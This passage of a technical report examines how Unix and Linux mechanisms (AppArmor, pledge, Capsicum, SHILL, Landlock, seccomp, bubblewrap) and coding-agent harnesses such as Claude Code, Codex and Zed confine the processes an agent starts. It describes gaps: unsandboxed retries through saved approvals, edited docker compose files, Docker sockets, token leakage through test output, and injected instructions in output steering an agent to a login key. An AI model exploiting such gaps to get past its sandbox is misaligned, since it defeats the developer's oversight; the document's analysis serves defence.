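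A rule that lets one program start another also has to specify which profile the new program gets. Arch Linux's *APPARMOR.D(5)* defines four basic modes:

| Mode | The new program runs under | If that profile is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ix | the parent's current profile | not applicable |
| px | a separate profile for that program | the kernel refuses to start it |
| cx | a child profile defined inside the parent's profile | the kernel refuses to start it |
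| ux | no profile | not applicable |

The choice between px and cx depends on whether the limits should apply however the program is started. px uses a separate profile, which can also apply when the developer runs the compiler by hand, while cx uses a child profile, which can confine the compiler only when the build tool starts it.

Other modes add a fallback for when the new program has no profile of its own. With pix, the program keeps its parent's profile, which is fairly safe. With pux, it runs unconfined, so a missing profile removes the protection without stopping the build. The manual describes any profile that uses plain ux as providing "negligible security".

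AppArmor's px, cx and ux modes also have capitalised forms, such as Px and Cx, which clean the environment. Without this cleaning, a parent could set a preloading variable and run its own code inside a child that has more permissions. Hardy's compiler misused its authority because a customer chose a file name, but here the parent could replace part of the program. The cleaning covers variables that affect how a program loads its libraries, but it would not remove a registry token.

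Unlike a sandbox that every child inherits, AppArmor can give a child more permissions than its parent. This helps in the case Roy described, where the compiler must read licensed source files that the agent must not. Only the compiler's profile, not the agent's, could allow access to those files. The compiler's exec rules would then keep the programs it starts from inheriting that access. But the agent could still reach the files by running the compiler with arguments it chooses, because an exec rule matches a program's path and not its arguments. Allowing only the build tool to start the compiler doesn't help much if the agent writes the build file.

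An administrator can stack profiles to rule out such increases. Arch Linux's *AA-EXEC(1)* explains that a process under several profiles may do only what all of them allow. Each profile's own rules still determine its transition at exec, so the outer profile needs suitable rules too.

### A four-line policy

These four lines could go inside the profile of a build tool that starts a compiler and a test runner:

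```
/home/dev/shop/** rw,
/usr/bin/cc ix,
/usr/bin/testrunner Cx -> tests,
profile tests { /home/dev/shop/** r, }
```

This profile lets the build tool read and write the project's files and start two programs. The tool can't open the developer's login key, although the account's permissions would allow that, and it can't use the network because no line in the profile grants access. A working profile would also have to list system libraries and temporary files.

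The compiler keeps the build tool's profile, so it has the same permissions. It can overwrite any file in the project, not just its own output, and it can start the test runner, which no compiler needs to do. But many compilers need to start an assembler or a linker, and the profile doesn't allow either. The administrator would have to add a line for each or write a child profile for the compiler.

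The test runner moves to the child profile "tests", whichever of the other two programs starts it. It may read the project but not change it. It can't start any program, so a test runner that launches its workers as separate programs would fail until someone added a rule for them.

The test runner still receives the registry token, because Cx doesn't remove ordinary environment variables. The test runner has no network access, so it can't use the token itself, but it could print the token in its test results. If the agent reads those results and has network access, it can send the token off the machine, so the test runner has more authority than its own permissions give it.

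The sample also assumes that both programs are in a system directory that the build tool can't change. In the web shop, however, the test runner is one of the project's installed packages, and the build tool can write to the project directory. A rule for a path in that directory would apply to whatever file was there when the build ran.

### Pledge: limits set by the parent program

OpenBSD, another Unix system, has a pledge system call that lets a program restrict itself and the program it starts next. The calling program keeps only a chosen set of abilities, such as reading files or using the internet. *PLEDGE(2)* divides these abilities into about three dozen groups. The program can later give up more abilities but can't take any back, and the kernel normally kills a process that tries to use an ability it has given up.

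The call's second argument, execpromises, sets the abilities that a program has when it starts through exec. A build tool could use it to start a compiler that may read and write files but not use the network. If the caller leaves this argument unset, the new program starts with no pledge and, in the manual's words, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon". A pledged program with permission to start others can therefore start one that is less restricted than itself. When execpromises is set, the kernel refuses to start set-user-ID programs.

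Whoever writes the parent program has to predict what the child will need, and may get this wrong. In *openbsd intro to update on pledge*, bsdb0y quotes the developers' answer, a promise named "error" that makes a forbidden call fail instead of killing the process. Their example is starting an editor without network access. bsdb0y also reproduces the announcement by OpenBSD's Theo de Raadt, who urges extreme caution with it because many programs never check whether a system call has failed and might continue in a bad state.

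AppArmor lets an administrator confine an existing build tool without changing its code. Using pledge requires modifying the program that starts the compiler, but whoever modifies it probably knows better than an administrator what the compiler is for.

### The case for and against checking each descendant

A check at exec happens when a program starts, so it can apply even to a program that npm had not yet downloaded when the developer approved "npm install".

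A monitor that periodically checks the list of running processes can miss short-lived ones. *ExecWeave* (2026), which describes a system for recording what agents' programs do, tested this with child processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. Checking every 20 milliseconds detected 18 of 30, and checking every half second detected none. Many build steps are short, so a complete record has to come from the exec call itself.

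Checking such rules slows the machine modestly. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents' processes in the kernel, measured a slowdown of 6.5% for a build of the Linux kernel and 1.9% for a replay of an agent's recorded actions, both with 32 rules active. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed below 8.4%. No rules matched during these tests, so the figures include the time spent checking rules but not handling violations. Sudo's INTERCEPT may cause a larger slowdown, and according to its manual, it can delay scripts that run many commands.

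People can't keep up with that number of checks. The *pidpersec example*, which demonstrates a tool for counting new processes, shows a Linux kernel build on a server with 36 processors. The build started between 1,279 and 2,517 processes in each of the 14 seconds shown, or about 23,600 in all. A person who spent five seconds on each would need about 33 hours to approve them all, though some may not have loaded a new program. A web shop's tests start far fewer processes, but even fifty prompts would be too many for a developer who already approves nearly everything.

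AppArmor has a mode that could produce such prompts. When no rule covers a request, the kernel sends it to a program outside the kernel for a decision and denies it if no answer comes. This seems useful for occasional unexpected requests if written rules already cover the routine ones.

Whoever writes those rules has to know what the build starts. AppArmor's complain mode helps by allowing and logging actions that the profile would otherwise refuse, and AppArmor's *profiles quick reference* recommends it for developing profiles. An administrator can run the build once and turn the log into rules. However, the log doesn't show which actions the build needed. If a malicious hook runs during that run, its actions appear in the log alongside the compiler's, and a careless administrator will allow both.

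Even with good rules, a program's name reveals little about its effects. A rule that allows the JavaScript interpreter allows any JavaScript program, and a rule that allows a shell allows any script. Checking the arguments helps only a little if they just name another file, as in the sharp package's install script. Name checks work best for programs that have good reason to start only one or two other programs, or none. For example, a test runner has no good reason to start a tool for publishing packages, and a rule can block that without any analysis of the tests.

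A check at exec also misses code that never starts a program. Malicious npm packages that activate when a program imports them run inside the test runner's own process, so INTERCEPT would not check them and log_subcmds would not record them. The "tests" profile in the sample policy would still keep that code from opening the login key, because its file limits apply to everything the test runner loads.

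## Capsicum and SHILL: giving a child process only chosen resources

An AppArmor profile belongs to a program, so a compiler usually runs under the same limits whichever project it is compiling. In a capability system, the parent process chooses which files, directories or connections to give each child it starts, and the child begins with access to nothing else.

### Starting a child with an empty list

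In 1966, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT described a hypothetical operating system in which each process had a list of capabilities and could use only what was on it. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter on the history of such systems, a process could start another in two ways. A fork gave the new process the same list as its creator, much as a Unix child keeps its parent's account. An operation called "create sphere" gave it an empty list, and the creator then copied in capabilities one at a time, choosing the access rights for each. A creator that could read and write a block of memory could choose to pass on only the right to read it, but could not pass on a capability it did not hold. The creator could also stop the child, examine its state and remove capabilities from its list.

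This helped with debugging because a mistake in a new procedure could not destroy the user's other data. MIT built a small version for a PDP-1 minicomputer with five terminals, and students used it until the mid-1970s.

Capability researchers use the term "endowment" for the rule that a new object starts with the references its creator chose to share with it. Miller and Shapiro model this step as a loader that takes a program's code and a set of references, and at first the new program can use only those references. They list exec as an operating-system counterpart, although a process that calls Unix's exec also keeps its user account. They sum up the model as "only connectivity begets connectivity", meaning that all access must come from earlier access.

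Let C(p) be the set of capabilities that process p holds. Endowment then gives, at the moment the child starts:

C(child) ⊆ C(parent), and therefore A(child) ⊆ A(parent)

If a child process holds only capabilities its parent also holds, it has no more authority than the parent, because the parent could have run the child's code itself with the same references and the same effects. This fails if the child can get authority another way, such as by opening files by name under the user's account or contacting a helper program that answers anyone. LaunchServices was such a helper for processes in Homebrew's sandbox.

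Dennis and Van Horn's design also let a process call a program with more access than the process itself had. The caller held an "entry" capability, which let it start the program but not access the program's files, and it could pass one capability with the call. In Roy's case, the licensed source files would be on the compiler's list but not the agent's. As with AppArmor, the agent would still choose the compiler's arguments, so the compiler would have to refuse any request that would copy the licensed text into its output.

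### Capsicum: no more opening files by name

Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum*, closed the route through file names in 2010 with an extension to FreeBSD, another Unix system.

A process enters capability mode by calling cap_enter. From then on, it cannot open a file by its full path, connect to a network address of its choice or look up another process by number. Full paths, network addresses and process numbers are global names, which mean the same thing to every process. Watson and colleagues list eleven kinds of global names in FreeBSD. All the process's descendants are in capability mode too, and none of them can leave it.

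A process sandboxed by Capsicum keeps the descriptors it already has, and it can use a directory's descriptor to open the files inside. With a descriptor for /lib, for example, it can open "libc.so.7" there, but not "../etc/passwd" or "/etc/passwd". Capsicum rejects any path containing "..", even one that would lead back into the same directory, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and escape.

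Ordinary descriptors can allow unexpected operations, such as changing a file's access settings through a read-only descriptor. To limit this, Capsicum can wrap a descriptor in a capability that grants only some of about 60 separate rights. A process can make a narrower capability from one it holds, but not a wider one. Children inherit capabilities through fork and exec, and a process can also send them to another process over a local connection.

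A parent that calls cap_enter and then forks may pass on descriptors the programmer forgot to close. Capsicum's library for starting sandboxes reduces this risk by closing every descriptor the program does not explicitly pass on. It also clears the memory that fork copied. The kernel stops processes in capability mode from gaining privileges through set-user-ID files.

Capsicum can also limit how long a child process runs. One of its calls creates a child and returns a descriptor for it, and closing that descriptor ends the child. A test runner's background worker started this way would normally stop when its parent did, unless processes held descriptors for each other in a loop.

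*Towards oblivious sandboxing with Capsicum* (Anderson, Godfrey and Watson, 2017) describes it as a strength that a Capsicum policy cannot block some operations while leaving equivalent ones open. Sudo's tracing method has this kind of gap because it misses execveat. Capsicum avoids many such gaps by placing its checks deep in the kernel. For instance, every path lookup goes through one function, so one check there covers all the system calls that use paths.

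### Four adapted programs and what they cost

Watson and colleagues changed four existing programs to use Capsicum:

| Program | Code added | What they ran into |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | about 10 lines | Looking up host names stopped working |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | 2 lines | The program still held a broad network socket and could change its database of addresses |
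| gzip, which compresses files | 409 lines | The compression setting did not reach the sandboxed part |
| Chromium, a web browser | about 100 lines | The change relied on Chromium's existing division into separate processes |

The tcpdump problem came from a library that read its settings file only when the program first looked up a host name. By then tcpdump had entered capability mode and could not open the file. Watson and colleagues fixed this by having a separate local program do the lookups. They noticed the missing setting in gzip because it made the sandboxed version run faster than the original.

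Chromium used a different sandbox on each system, so Capsicum can be compared with the others. The Windows version needed about 22,000 lines of code, and one of the Linux versions about 11,000. A policy for SELinux, a Linux security system that enforces rules set by administrators, took only 200 lines, but it put all of Chromium's sandboxes under the same rules and let them read every file in /etc. Watson and colleagues attribute such broad policies to the difficulty of writing and maintaining narrow ones.

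The runtime overhead was small. Using a wrapped descriptor instead of a plain one added about 0.06 microseconds to each call, a slowdown of at most 10%. Creating a sandbox, exchanging one message with it and ending it took 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for an ordinary fork and exec. Sandboxing gzip added 2.4 milliseconds to each run, which hardly mattered for files larger than half a megabyte.

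The overhead would be small even for a large build. At these speeds, giving each of the roughly 23,600 processes in the Linux kernel build described earlier its own sandbox would add about 16 seconds of processor time. The build's 36 processors provided about 500 seconds in total while it ran.

Watson and colleagues consider programming effort the largest problem. Splitting a program into sandboxed parts turns it into several programs that exchange messages, and these are harder to write and debug than a single program. The programmer also has to work out where to split it and whether the split protects anything.

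The larger difficulty for a coding agent is that the harness starts programs written by other people. If the harness entered capability mode and then tried to start npm in the ordinary way, npm would not load. A program file normally gives the path of the run-time linker, which loads the program's libraries, and the kernel could no longer open that path.

### SHILL: a contract for each script

SHILL (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) is a scripting language for FreeBSD, used mainly to launch other programs, that lets the script starting a program choose the program's resources. SHILL scripts cannot open files by name and must receive capabilities from their callers. Each function a script exports has a contract that lists the capabilities the function takes and the operations it may perform on them. If the function attempts anything the contract doesn't allow, SHILL stops the script and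 reports which part broke the contract.

Some code still has to turn file names into capabilities. In SHILL, short "ambient scripts" do this. They run with the user's full authority but can do little except open files and call functions that have contracts.

One of the paper's examples runs jpeginfo, an ordinary program that prints information about JPEG pictures. The function that starts it has this contract:

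```
provide jpeginfo : {wallet : native_wallet, out : file(+write,+append), arg : file(+read,+path)} → void;
```

The function may write to "out", and it may read the picture "arg" and learn its path. The wallet is a collection of capabilities for programs and libraries. Running the script involves four steps:

1. The ambient script opens the picture, dog.jpg. This capability carries all the rights the user has on the file, including the right to change it.
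2. The ambient script fills the wallet from the directories that hold programs and libraries. It then calls the function with the wallet, the standard output and the picture.
3. The contract removes every right on the picture except reading it and learning its path. The function finds jpeginfo in the wallet, runs a standard tool named ldd to list the libraries jpeginfo uses, and collects capabilities for those as well.
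4. SHILL forks a process, grants it the collected capabilities, closes the list to further additions and starts jpeginfo.

Jpeginfo has no code for handling capabilities. It receives the picture's path as text and opens the file in the usual way. The kernel resolves the path one directory at a time and checks at each step what the sandbox may do. Jpeginfo can therefore still open files by name, but only those the sandbox has capabilities for. The user's ordinary permissions also apply. If jpeginfo tried to open the developer's login key, it would get an error and could continue its work.

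Any process that jpeginfo started would join the same sandbox. A program written with SHILL in mind can instead start a child in a new sandbox with fewer capabilities. A process can signal only processes in its own sandbox or in one below it.

The SHILL prototype relies on a FreeBSD framework that does not check reads and writes on terminals. The contract for jpeginfo lets it write to its output but not read from it. If the output is a terminal, however, jpeginfo can still read from it. Moore and colleagues suggest not giving terminals to sandboxed programs until the framework has these checks.

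### Grading homework and installing an editor

The grading case study is the closest to a coding agent's work because it compiles and runs unreviewed code. Moore and colleagues started with a 61-line Bash script that compiled each student's submission and ran it against tests. They first put the whole script in one sandbox, which took 44 lines of SHILL. The sandbox kept student code from changing the tests or the rest of the server, but one student's program could still read another's submission.

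They then rewrote the grading script in SHILL, which took 94 lines in all. The new script started separate sandboxes for each submission, so a student's program could not read other submissions or change its own grade. This would be hard to do in AppArmor with one profile for the compiler, because the compiler needs different files on each run.

The SHILL script for installing the Emacs text editor gives each step its own contract. Only the download function can use the network. Only the install function can write to the installation directory, and it cannot read or change files that were already there. The uninstall function can remove only the files on a fixed list. Homebrew 7 also separates downloading from installing, but SHILL's contracts separate compiling from installing as well. The other case studies were a sandbox for the Apache web server and a search through FreeBSD's source code.

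Most tasks took between no measurable extra time and 21% more. The SHILL version of the grading script took 13% longer than the Bash script, although it created 5,371 sandboxes. Three tasks were much slower:

| Task | Slowdown | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading Emacs | 1.73 times | Starting the SHILL language |
| Uninstalling Emacs | 6.61 times | Starting the SHILL language |
| Searching source files, with a separate sandbox for each match | 6.01 times | Creating 15,292 sandboxes and checking contracts |

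The uninstall figure is high mainly because starting the language took 0.65 of the task's 0.8 seconds. The source search is a better guide to the slowdown to expect in builds, which also start many short-lived processes. Moore and colleagues had not yet optimised the prototype.

### A contract for the web shop's compiler

In the web shop, the compiler needs the C library's source files, some header files that describe other libraries, and a directory for its output. A contract in the style of SHILL might be:

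```
provide compile :
  {source  : is_dir && readonly,
   headers : is_dir && readonly,
   output  : dir(+create_file with full_priv),
   tools   : native_wallet} → void;
```

The compiler could create files in the output directory and use them without restriction, but it could not change existing files there. It could not read the login key, and it would have no network access because the contract grants none. Under the sample AppArmor policy, by contrast, the compiler could overwrite any file in the project.

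A contract is also more useful for the approver to read than a command, because it states an upper limit on the command's effects. The sandbox enforces that limit whatever the compiler's code does. Moore and colleagues argue that a contract is much easier to check than the script behind it, but add that the contract may come from someone untrustworthy.

In the short contract, "tools" stands for a longer list of resources. Even cat, which does little more than copy its input to its output, needed eight capabilities for libraries and configuration files, besides those for the program itself and its input and output. The grading script failed at first because the compiler for OCaml, the language the students used, could not read a directory where it looks for libraries. After Moore and colleagues added that directory, a related tool failed because it could not write to /tmp, the shared directory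 for temporary files. A C compiler would probably also need an assembler, a linker, the system headers and somewhere to put temporary files.

SHILL has several ways to find these resources. The ldd tool lists the libraries a program file declares, but not the files the program opens while running. For those, SHILL's standard library accepts a hand-written table of known dependencies. SHILL also has a debugging mode that grants and logs whatever access a program requests. Moore and colleagues found the log a useful starting point, though they needed it less as the standard library grew. The debugging mode has the same drawback as AppArmor's complain mode, so a developer would have to make the log with a version of the program they already trusted.

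A longer list of resources doesn't have to give a child process much more authority. Moore and colleagues granted access to /tmp so the compiler could use temporary files, but their contract let the sandboxed processes read, change or delete only the files and directories they had created there.

The compiler is harder to restrict because the harness doesn't start it directly. Suppose the harness starts "npm install" in a SHILL sandbox. Npm needs the network and the project's files, so the sandbox must include both. The install hook and the compiler run in the same sandbox and get the same access. Only the program that starts the compiler can give it the shorter list, and in the web shop that program is the install hook, whose author may be the attacker. Npm could instead start each hook in a narrower sandbox, but npm's developers would have to build that. The Emacs script avoids the problem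 because it starts every step itself.

### Existing programs open files by name

The main objection to capability systems is that most programs were written to find their own settings, libraries and temporary files by name, and they fail when those names no longer work. The objection is strong for a build, which may run dozens of programs, each by a different author. Anderson (2017), in *Oblivious sandboxing*, adds that a program that has to cooperate in its own sandboxing can also skip it. This makes the protection worthless against an install hook from a stranger.

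If a library is changed to use Capsicum, the programs that call it do not need to be changed. Laurie (2012), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, reported modifying libtiff, a library for reading image files, so that it ran part of its work in a Capsicum sandbox. At that point it worked for a couple of trivial programs. This approach protects a program from a hostile image file, but a developer running a hostile program is not protected, because that program can avoid the library.

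Other proposals translate file names outside the program. Anderson wanted to start moderately complex programs, such as compilers, inside a sandbox without modifying them. The FreeBSD work towards this included changes to the run-time linker and a library that manages directories opened in advance. A request to open a file by its full path can then become a request relative to one of those directories. Stone, in *Oblivious Sandboxing with Capsicum and EBPF*, proposes running small translation programs in the kernel whenever a process makes a system call. Stone proposes this because outside projects are unlikely to accept large patches to support Capsicum.

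Watson and colleagues also considered Plash, a shell that keeps the user's authority and sandboxes each program it starts. This works well for programs that only read from one descriptor and write to another, as cat does in the earlier example. It works less well for gzip, which usually takes a file name and does several things that need the user's authority. Plash would need special code for gzip, and Watson and colleagues thought such code might be at least as awkward in the shell as in gzip itself.

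SHILL addresses the objection most directly because its kernel module lets unmodified programs keep using names. Its case studies include compilers, a web server and the building of a large program, so the approach works beyond toy examples. But the prototype blocks several ways for processes to share memory and exchange messages, and programs that rely on those would fail. Using names also reintroduces Hardy's confused deputy problem, because a sandboxed program that accepts a path from someone else can still misuse any file its sandbox may reach. SHILL was also a research prototype for one version of FreeBSD, and Edge (2012) reported in *Capsicum* that Capsicum itself had only "experimental" status when it first shipped with the system.

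A coding agent could help write contracts. After a failed build, it could read the error message, identify the directory missing from the contract and propose a line to add it. But the agent might request the whole home directory when the compiler needs only one settings file. The build would succeed either way, so the developer would have to notice that the request was too broad before approving it.

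## Claude Code and Sandlock: restrictions that every child process inherits

A SHILL contract can give the compiler its own short list of files, but somebody has to write the list, and the program that starts the compiler has to apply it. Most sandboxed coding agents use a coarser method. The harness sets limits once, before a command starts, and the operating system enforces them on every process in the tree. The install hook, the compiler and the test runner all get the same limits, and none of them has to do anything to apply them.

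### Restrictions that survive fork and exec

The harness, or a small helper program that it starts, creates a child process that at first runs only trusted code. That code uses the kernel to restrict its own process and then calls exec to load the shell, so the limits are in force before any untrusted code runs. Each later fork copies the limits to the new child, and exec leaves them in place. Both calls treat the user account the same way.

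Landlock is a Linux feature that lets ordinary programs restrict themselves without an administrator's help. A program lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as writing files or opening connections, and then adds rules for what to allow. In an example from *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a process may read and run the files under /usr and look up host names, but may not write any file. Landlock can also stop a process from sending signals, such as the one that ends a program, to processes outside its sandbox. It first covered files, and later versions added network ports, signals and some of the root account's special powers.

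Each set of rules that a process adds becomes a new layer. If R₁ to Rₙ are the actions that the layers allow, the process may do directly only what lies in

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Another layer can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so npm could add a stricter layer before starting an install hook, even inside an agent's sandbox.

Seccomp, which sudo uses for its NOEXEC rules, filters system calls. For each call, the filter receives the call's number and up to six argument values. It can allow the call, make it fail, end the process or forward the call to a supervisor program. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the kernel runs every filter attached to a process and applies the most severe result. The filter receives a file name only as a memory address, so seccomp is a poor tool for protecting particular files.

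Bubblewrap is a small program that uses Linux namespaces, which give a process its own view of the system. In a simple example from Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, bubblewrap runs a command with the whole file system read-only. A harness can keep the project directory writable and can also put the command in a network namespace with no outside connection.

On macOS, harnesses use Seatbelt, a sandbox that comes with the system. The harness writes a profile of permitted operations and starts the command under it.

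### Why a child can't remove the limits

The kernel stores the limits outside the process's own memory. Salaün writes that a process under Landlock can add restrictions but cannot remove them.

A process might still try to escape these limits by running a program with more privileges. Linux therefore requires an ordinary process to set no_new_privs before it uses Landlock or seccomp, which stops set-user-ID programs from giving it extra permissions. This also protects those programs from a malicious seccomp filter, which could make a root program's attempt to give up its privileges appear to succeed, so that the program would then do risky work as root.

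A sandboxed process could also bypass its restrictions by debugging an unrestricted program and making that program act for it. To prevent this, Landlock lets a sandboxed process debug only processes that are at least as restricted as itself.

Child processes also inherit environment variables, but these make poor restrictions. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes an early version for OpenAI's coding agent that set network variables to a dead address and placed dummy versions of some network programs first in the search path. This stopped many ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls the protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself.

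OpenAI wanted to use the Windows firewall instead, but the firewall's rules couldn't target a single restricted process tree. They could target a user account, so Codex now runs sandboxed commands under dedicated accounts, and the firewall blocks one of these accounts from the network. Setting this up requires administrator rights.

### Claude Code's sandbox: files and network

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer turns it on. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and it doesn't support native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, though a setting can prevent it from starting in that case.

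According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can write to the project directory, a temporary directory and any directories the developer adds. It can read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials, unless the developer blocks access to them.

The sandbox keeps some project files read-only, including Claude Code's own settings, git's hooks and shell start-up files, because Claude Code or another program may later run them or load settings from them. The developer can exempt one of these files only by turning off all the sandbox's file limits. The Shai-Hulud worm wrote a hook into Claude Code's settings, and this sandbox would have blocked that write.

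A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox to forward connections. Environment variables contain the proxy's address for the command's programs to use. OpenAI's Windows prototype used the same kind of variables, but in Claude Code's sandbox a program that ignores them can't connect at all. Most database drivers ignore them, so they fail in the sandbox even when the developer has allowed the host.

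The proxy's list of allowed hosts starts empty. In ordinary interactive mode, the developer gets a prompt when a command needs a new host. A plain "yes" allows the host for the session, and another answer saves it for future sessions.

The proxy checks the name of the requested host and normally doesn't read encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak. The Nx script uploaded its stolen data to GitHub, which many developers would readily allow.

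### Running sandboxed commands without asking

Claude Code's auto-allow mode runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval. The developer accepts in advance anything a command could do within the sandbox, and no longer has to guess what "npm test" will start. In the earlier notation, a written set of limits replaces S, which existed only in the approver's mind. These limits usually allow more than any one command needs.

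Claude Code still applies rules that forbid a command or require a prompt for a particular kind of command, such as pushing code to a server. A command such as "FOO=bar npm test" goes through ordinary approval, because a variable in front of a command can change which program runs.

Claude Code also has an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in place of the developer. If the sandbox is on in this mode, the agent lists the hosts each command needs, and the second model reviews them together with the command. If it approves, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. This suits the web shop better than approving hosts for a whole session, because "npm test" would not keep the registry access that "npm install" needed.

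### Commands that fail inside the sandbox

When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode, the developer sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the second model decides whether the command runs, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, it runs without a prompt.

Saved approvals weaken the sandbox because a rule that allows a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. Suppose the web shop's developer saved a rule that allows "npm test", perhaps long before turning on the sandbox. If the tests later fail in the sandbox, the agent can rerun them with the developer's full authority and without a prompt.

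Setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to false turns off these retries. Developers can also keep them and add a rule that always asks first.

Another setting, excludedCommands, lists commands that always run outside the sandbox. It matches the text of the command, so it has the weaknesses of other text rules. Anthropic gives the example of "docker compose", which follows instructions in a project file. If a developer excludes that command, the agent can edit the file and then run the command outside the sandbox.

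### Codex and Zed

Codex and Zed have stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, git, package managers and test runners inherit Codex's limits when Codex starts them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* details those limits, and Zed's *Sandboxing* details the limits on Zed's agent.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the developer's machine | Zed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On by default | no | yes | yes, since version 1.14 |
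| Can read | nearly the whole computer | nearly the whole computer | most of the file system |
| Can write | project and temporary directories | project and temporary directories | project and temporary directories |
| Git's data in the project | hooks and settings are read-only | all read-only | all read-only |
| Network | hosts that someone approves | off until someone approves | off until someone approves |

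All three use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but they treat git differently. A commit changes git's data, so Zed's agent can't commit from its terminal without leaving the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of git's data that could make git run other programs, so commits still work inside the sandbox.

Zed's agent has to give a reason when it asks for more access. The developer can grant it for one action, for the current conversation or permanently.

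While the developer is reading the prompt, another process could also replace the directory being approved with a link to a different one. On Linux, Zed opens the directory and keeps the descriptor, so the approval applies to the directory itself rather than to its path. If the path now points to a different directory, Zed refuses to run the command.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compare the sandboxes of six harnesses:

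| Harness | Sandbox | Mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | developer turns it on | bubblewrap |
| Codex | on, with a fallback | Landlock |
| OpenCode | none | none |
| Gemini CLI | developer turns it on | Docker |
| Cursor | on, with a fallback | Landlock |
| VS Code Copilot | developer turns it on | bubblewrap |

"Fallback" means the harness offers to rerun a failed command without the sandbox. The table is already out of date. OpenAI's current documentation lists bubblewrap and seccomp for Codex on Linux, a change that came with version 0.115.

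In 41 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Problems included blocking legitimate builds and tests and leaving files inside the boundary unprotected. They add that repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox push users to turn it off.

### Credentials inside the boundary

If a sandbox lets a command read a credential, every process the command starts can read it too. In the web shop, Claude Code's sandbox would limit the C library's install hook as follows:

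| What the hook tries to do | No sandbox | Default sandbox | Sandbox that denies the key and token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the developer's documents | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Read the login key | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Read the registry token | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Publish a package with the token | succeeds | succeeds once the registry is an allowed host | fails |
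| Send data to an unknown server | succeeds | needs approval | needs approval |

The developer has to list each credential to block, because Claude Code has no built-in list. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar beta feature for Codex that can make every file of a certain type in the project unreadable, such as the ".env" files where developers often keep passwords.

Denying the token prevents "npm install" from fetching private packages. Claude Code can instead mask a credential. Commands then receive a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real token into requests to approved hosts. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and the setting that allows decryption is experimental.

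With masking, a hook can't copy the token and send it to an attacker, but it still has the authority to use it. If the hook sends the registry a request to publish a package and includes the placeholder, the proxy will insert the real token. Masking works better with a token that can only download packages.

### Services outside the process tree

Child processes inherit their parent's restrictions. But if a sandboxed process gets a program outside the sandbox to start a new process, the new process descends from that program and doesn't inherit the sandbox's limits.

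Docker, which runs programs in containers, is a common example. Its command-line program sends requests to a background service through a Unix socket, a connection point for programs on the same computer. The service then starts the container, usually with root's authority. Anthropic warns that access to this socket effectively gives a command access to the whole machine, although a list of the command's permissions would show only one extra socket.

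macOS has similar services for opening applications, and Homebrew had to close a sandbox escape through one of them. Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control each other. Zed limits sandboxed commands to a list of system services that developer tools need, and the list excludes services that can start programs.

On Linux, Zed stops sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets. Claude Code does this only if the developer has installed an optional seccomp filter. Landlock has also added controls for these sockets, but Salaün notes that its limit on one type doesn't affect a socket that is already connected. Child processes inherit open sockets, so a harness also has to close any connection the command shouldn't have.

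Blocking such services breaks the tools that depend on them. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside it. A developer whose tests use a database in a container may therefore have to give its Docker commands full access.

The agent runs outside the process tree but reads its output. If a test runner prints text written to look like instructions, the agent may act on it. Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files also run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. A developer who blocks the login key in the sandbox settings therefore has to block it for the file tools as well, or the test runner's output may lead the agent to read the key.

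### One boundary for installing and testing

In the web shop, installation needs the network and write access to the package folder, while the tests need neither. If one set of limits covers both, it has to allow everything installation needs, so the tests get that access too.

Similarly, a developer who makes npm's cache writable so that "npm install" works in the sandbox also lets the tests write there.

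The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex separates setup from the agent's work. The setup stage can use the network and any secrets the developer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. This suits a project whose dependencies are known from the start, but an agent that later needs another library has to do without it or get network access.

On a developer's own machine, a harness could give each command its own limits. That works in the web shop, where the agent runs the two commands separately, but not when one script installs the packages and then tests them, because all the script's processes start under the same limits.

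### Sandlock: limits that tighten during a run

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights and can tighten its limits while a command is running. Multikernel Technologies, where Wang works, publishes the sandbox as open source.

Sandlock leaves a decision to the kernel when the answer is known before the command starts. Landlock enforces the fixed rules for files, ports and signals, and a seccomp filter blocks certain system calls entirely. When a decision depends on a value that exists only once the command is running, such as the address a program tries to contact, seccomp pauses the system call and forwards it to a supervisor in the parent process.

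The harness can give the supervisor a short function to run at such moments. Here is one for the web shop, adapted from Wang and Zheng's sample:

```
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("testrunner"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])
    return 0
```

Suppose a script runs "npm install" and then "npm test":

1. Sandlock forks a child, which applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter to itself. The rules allow access to the project and the system's libraries, but not to the rest of the home directory, so the login key is out of reach.
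2. The child waits until the supervisor is ready and then calls exec to start the script.
3. "npm install" tries to contact the registry. The supervisor finds the address on its list and makes the connection for npm.
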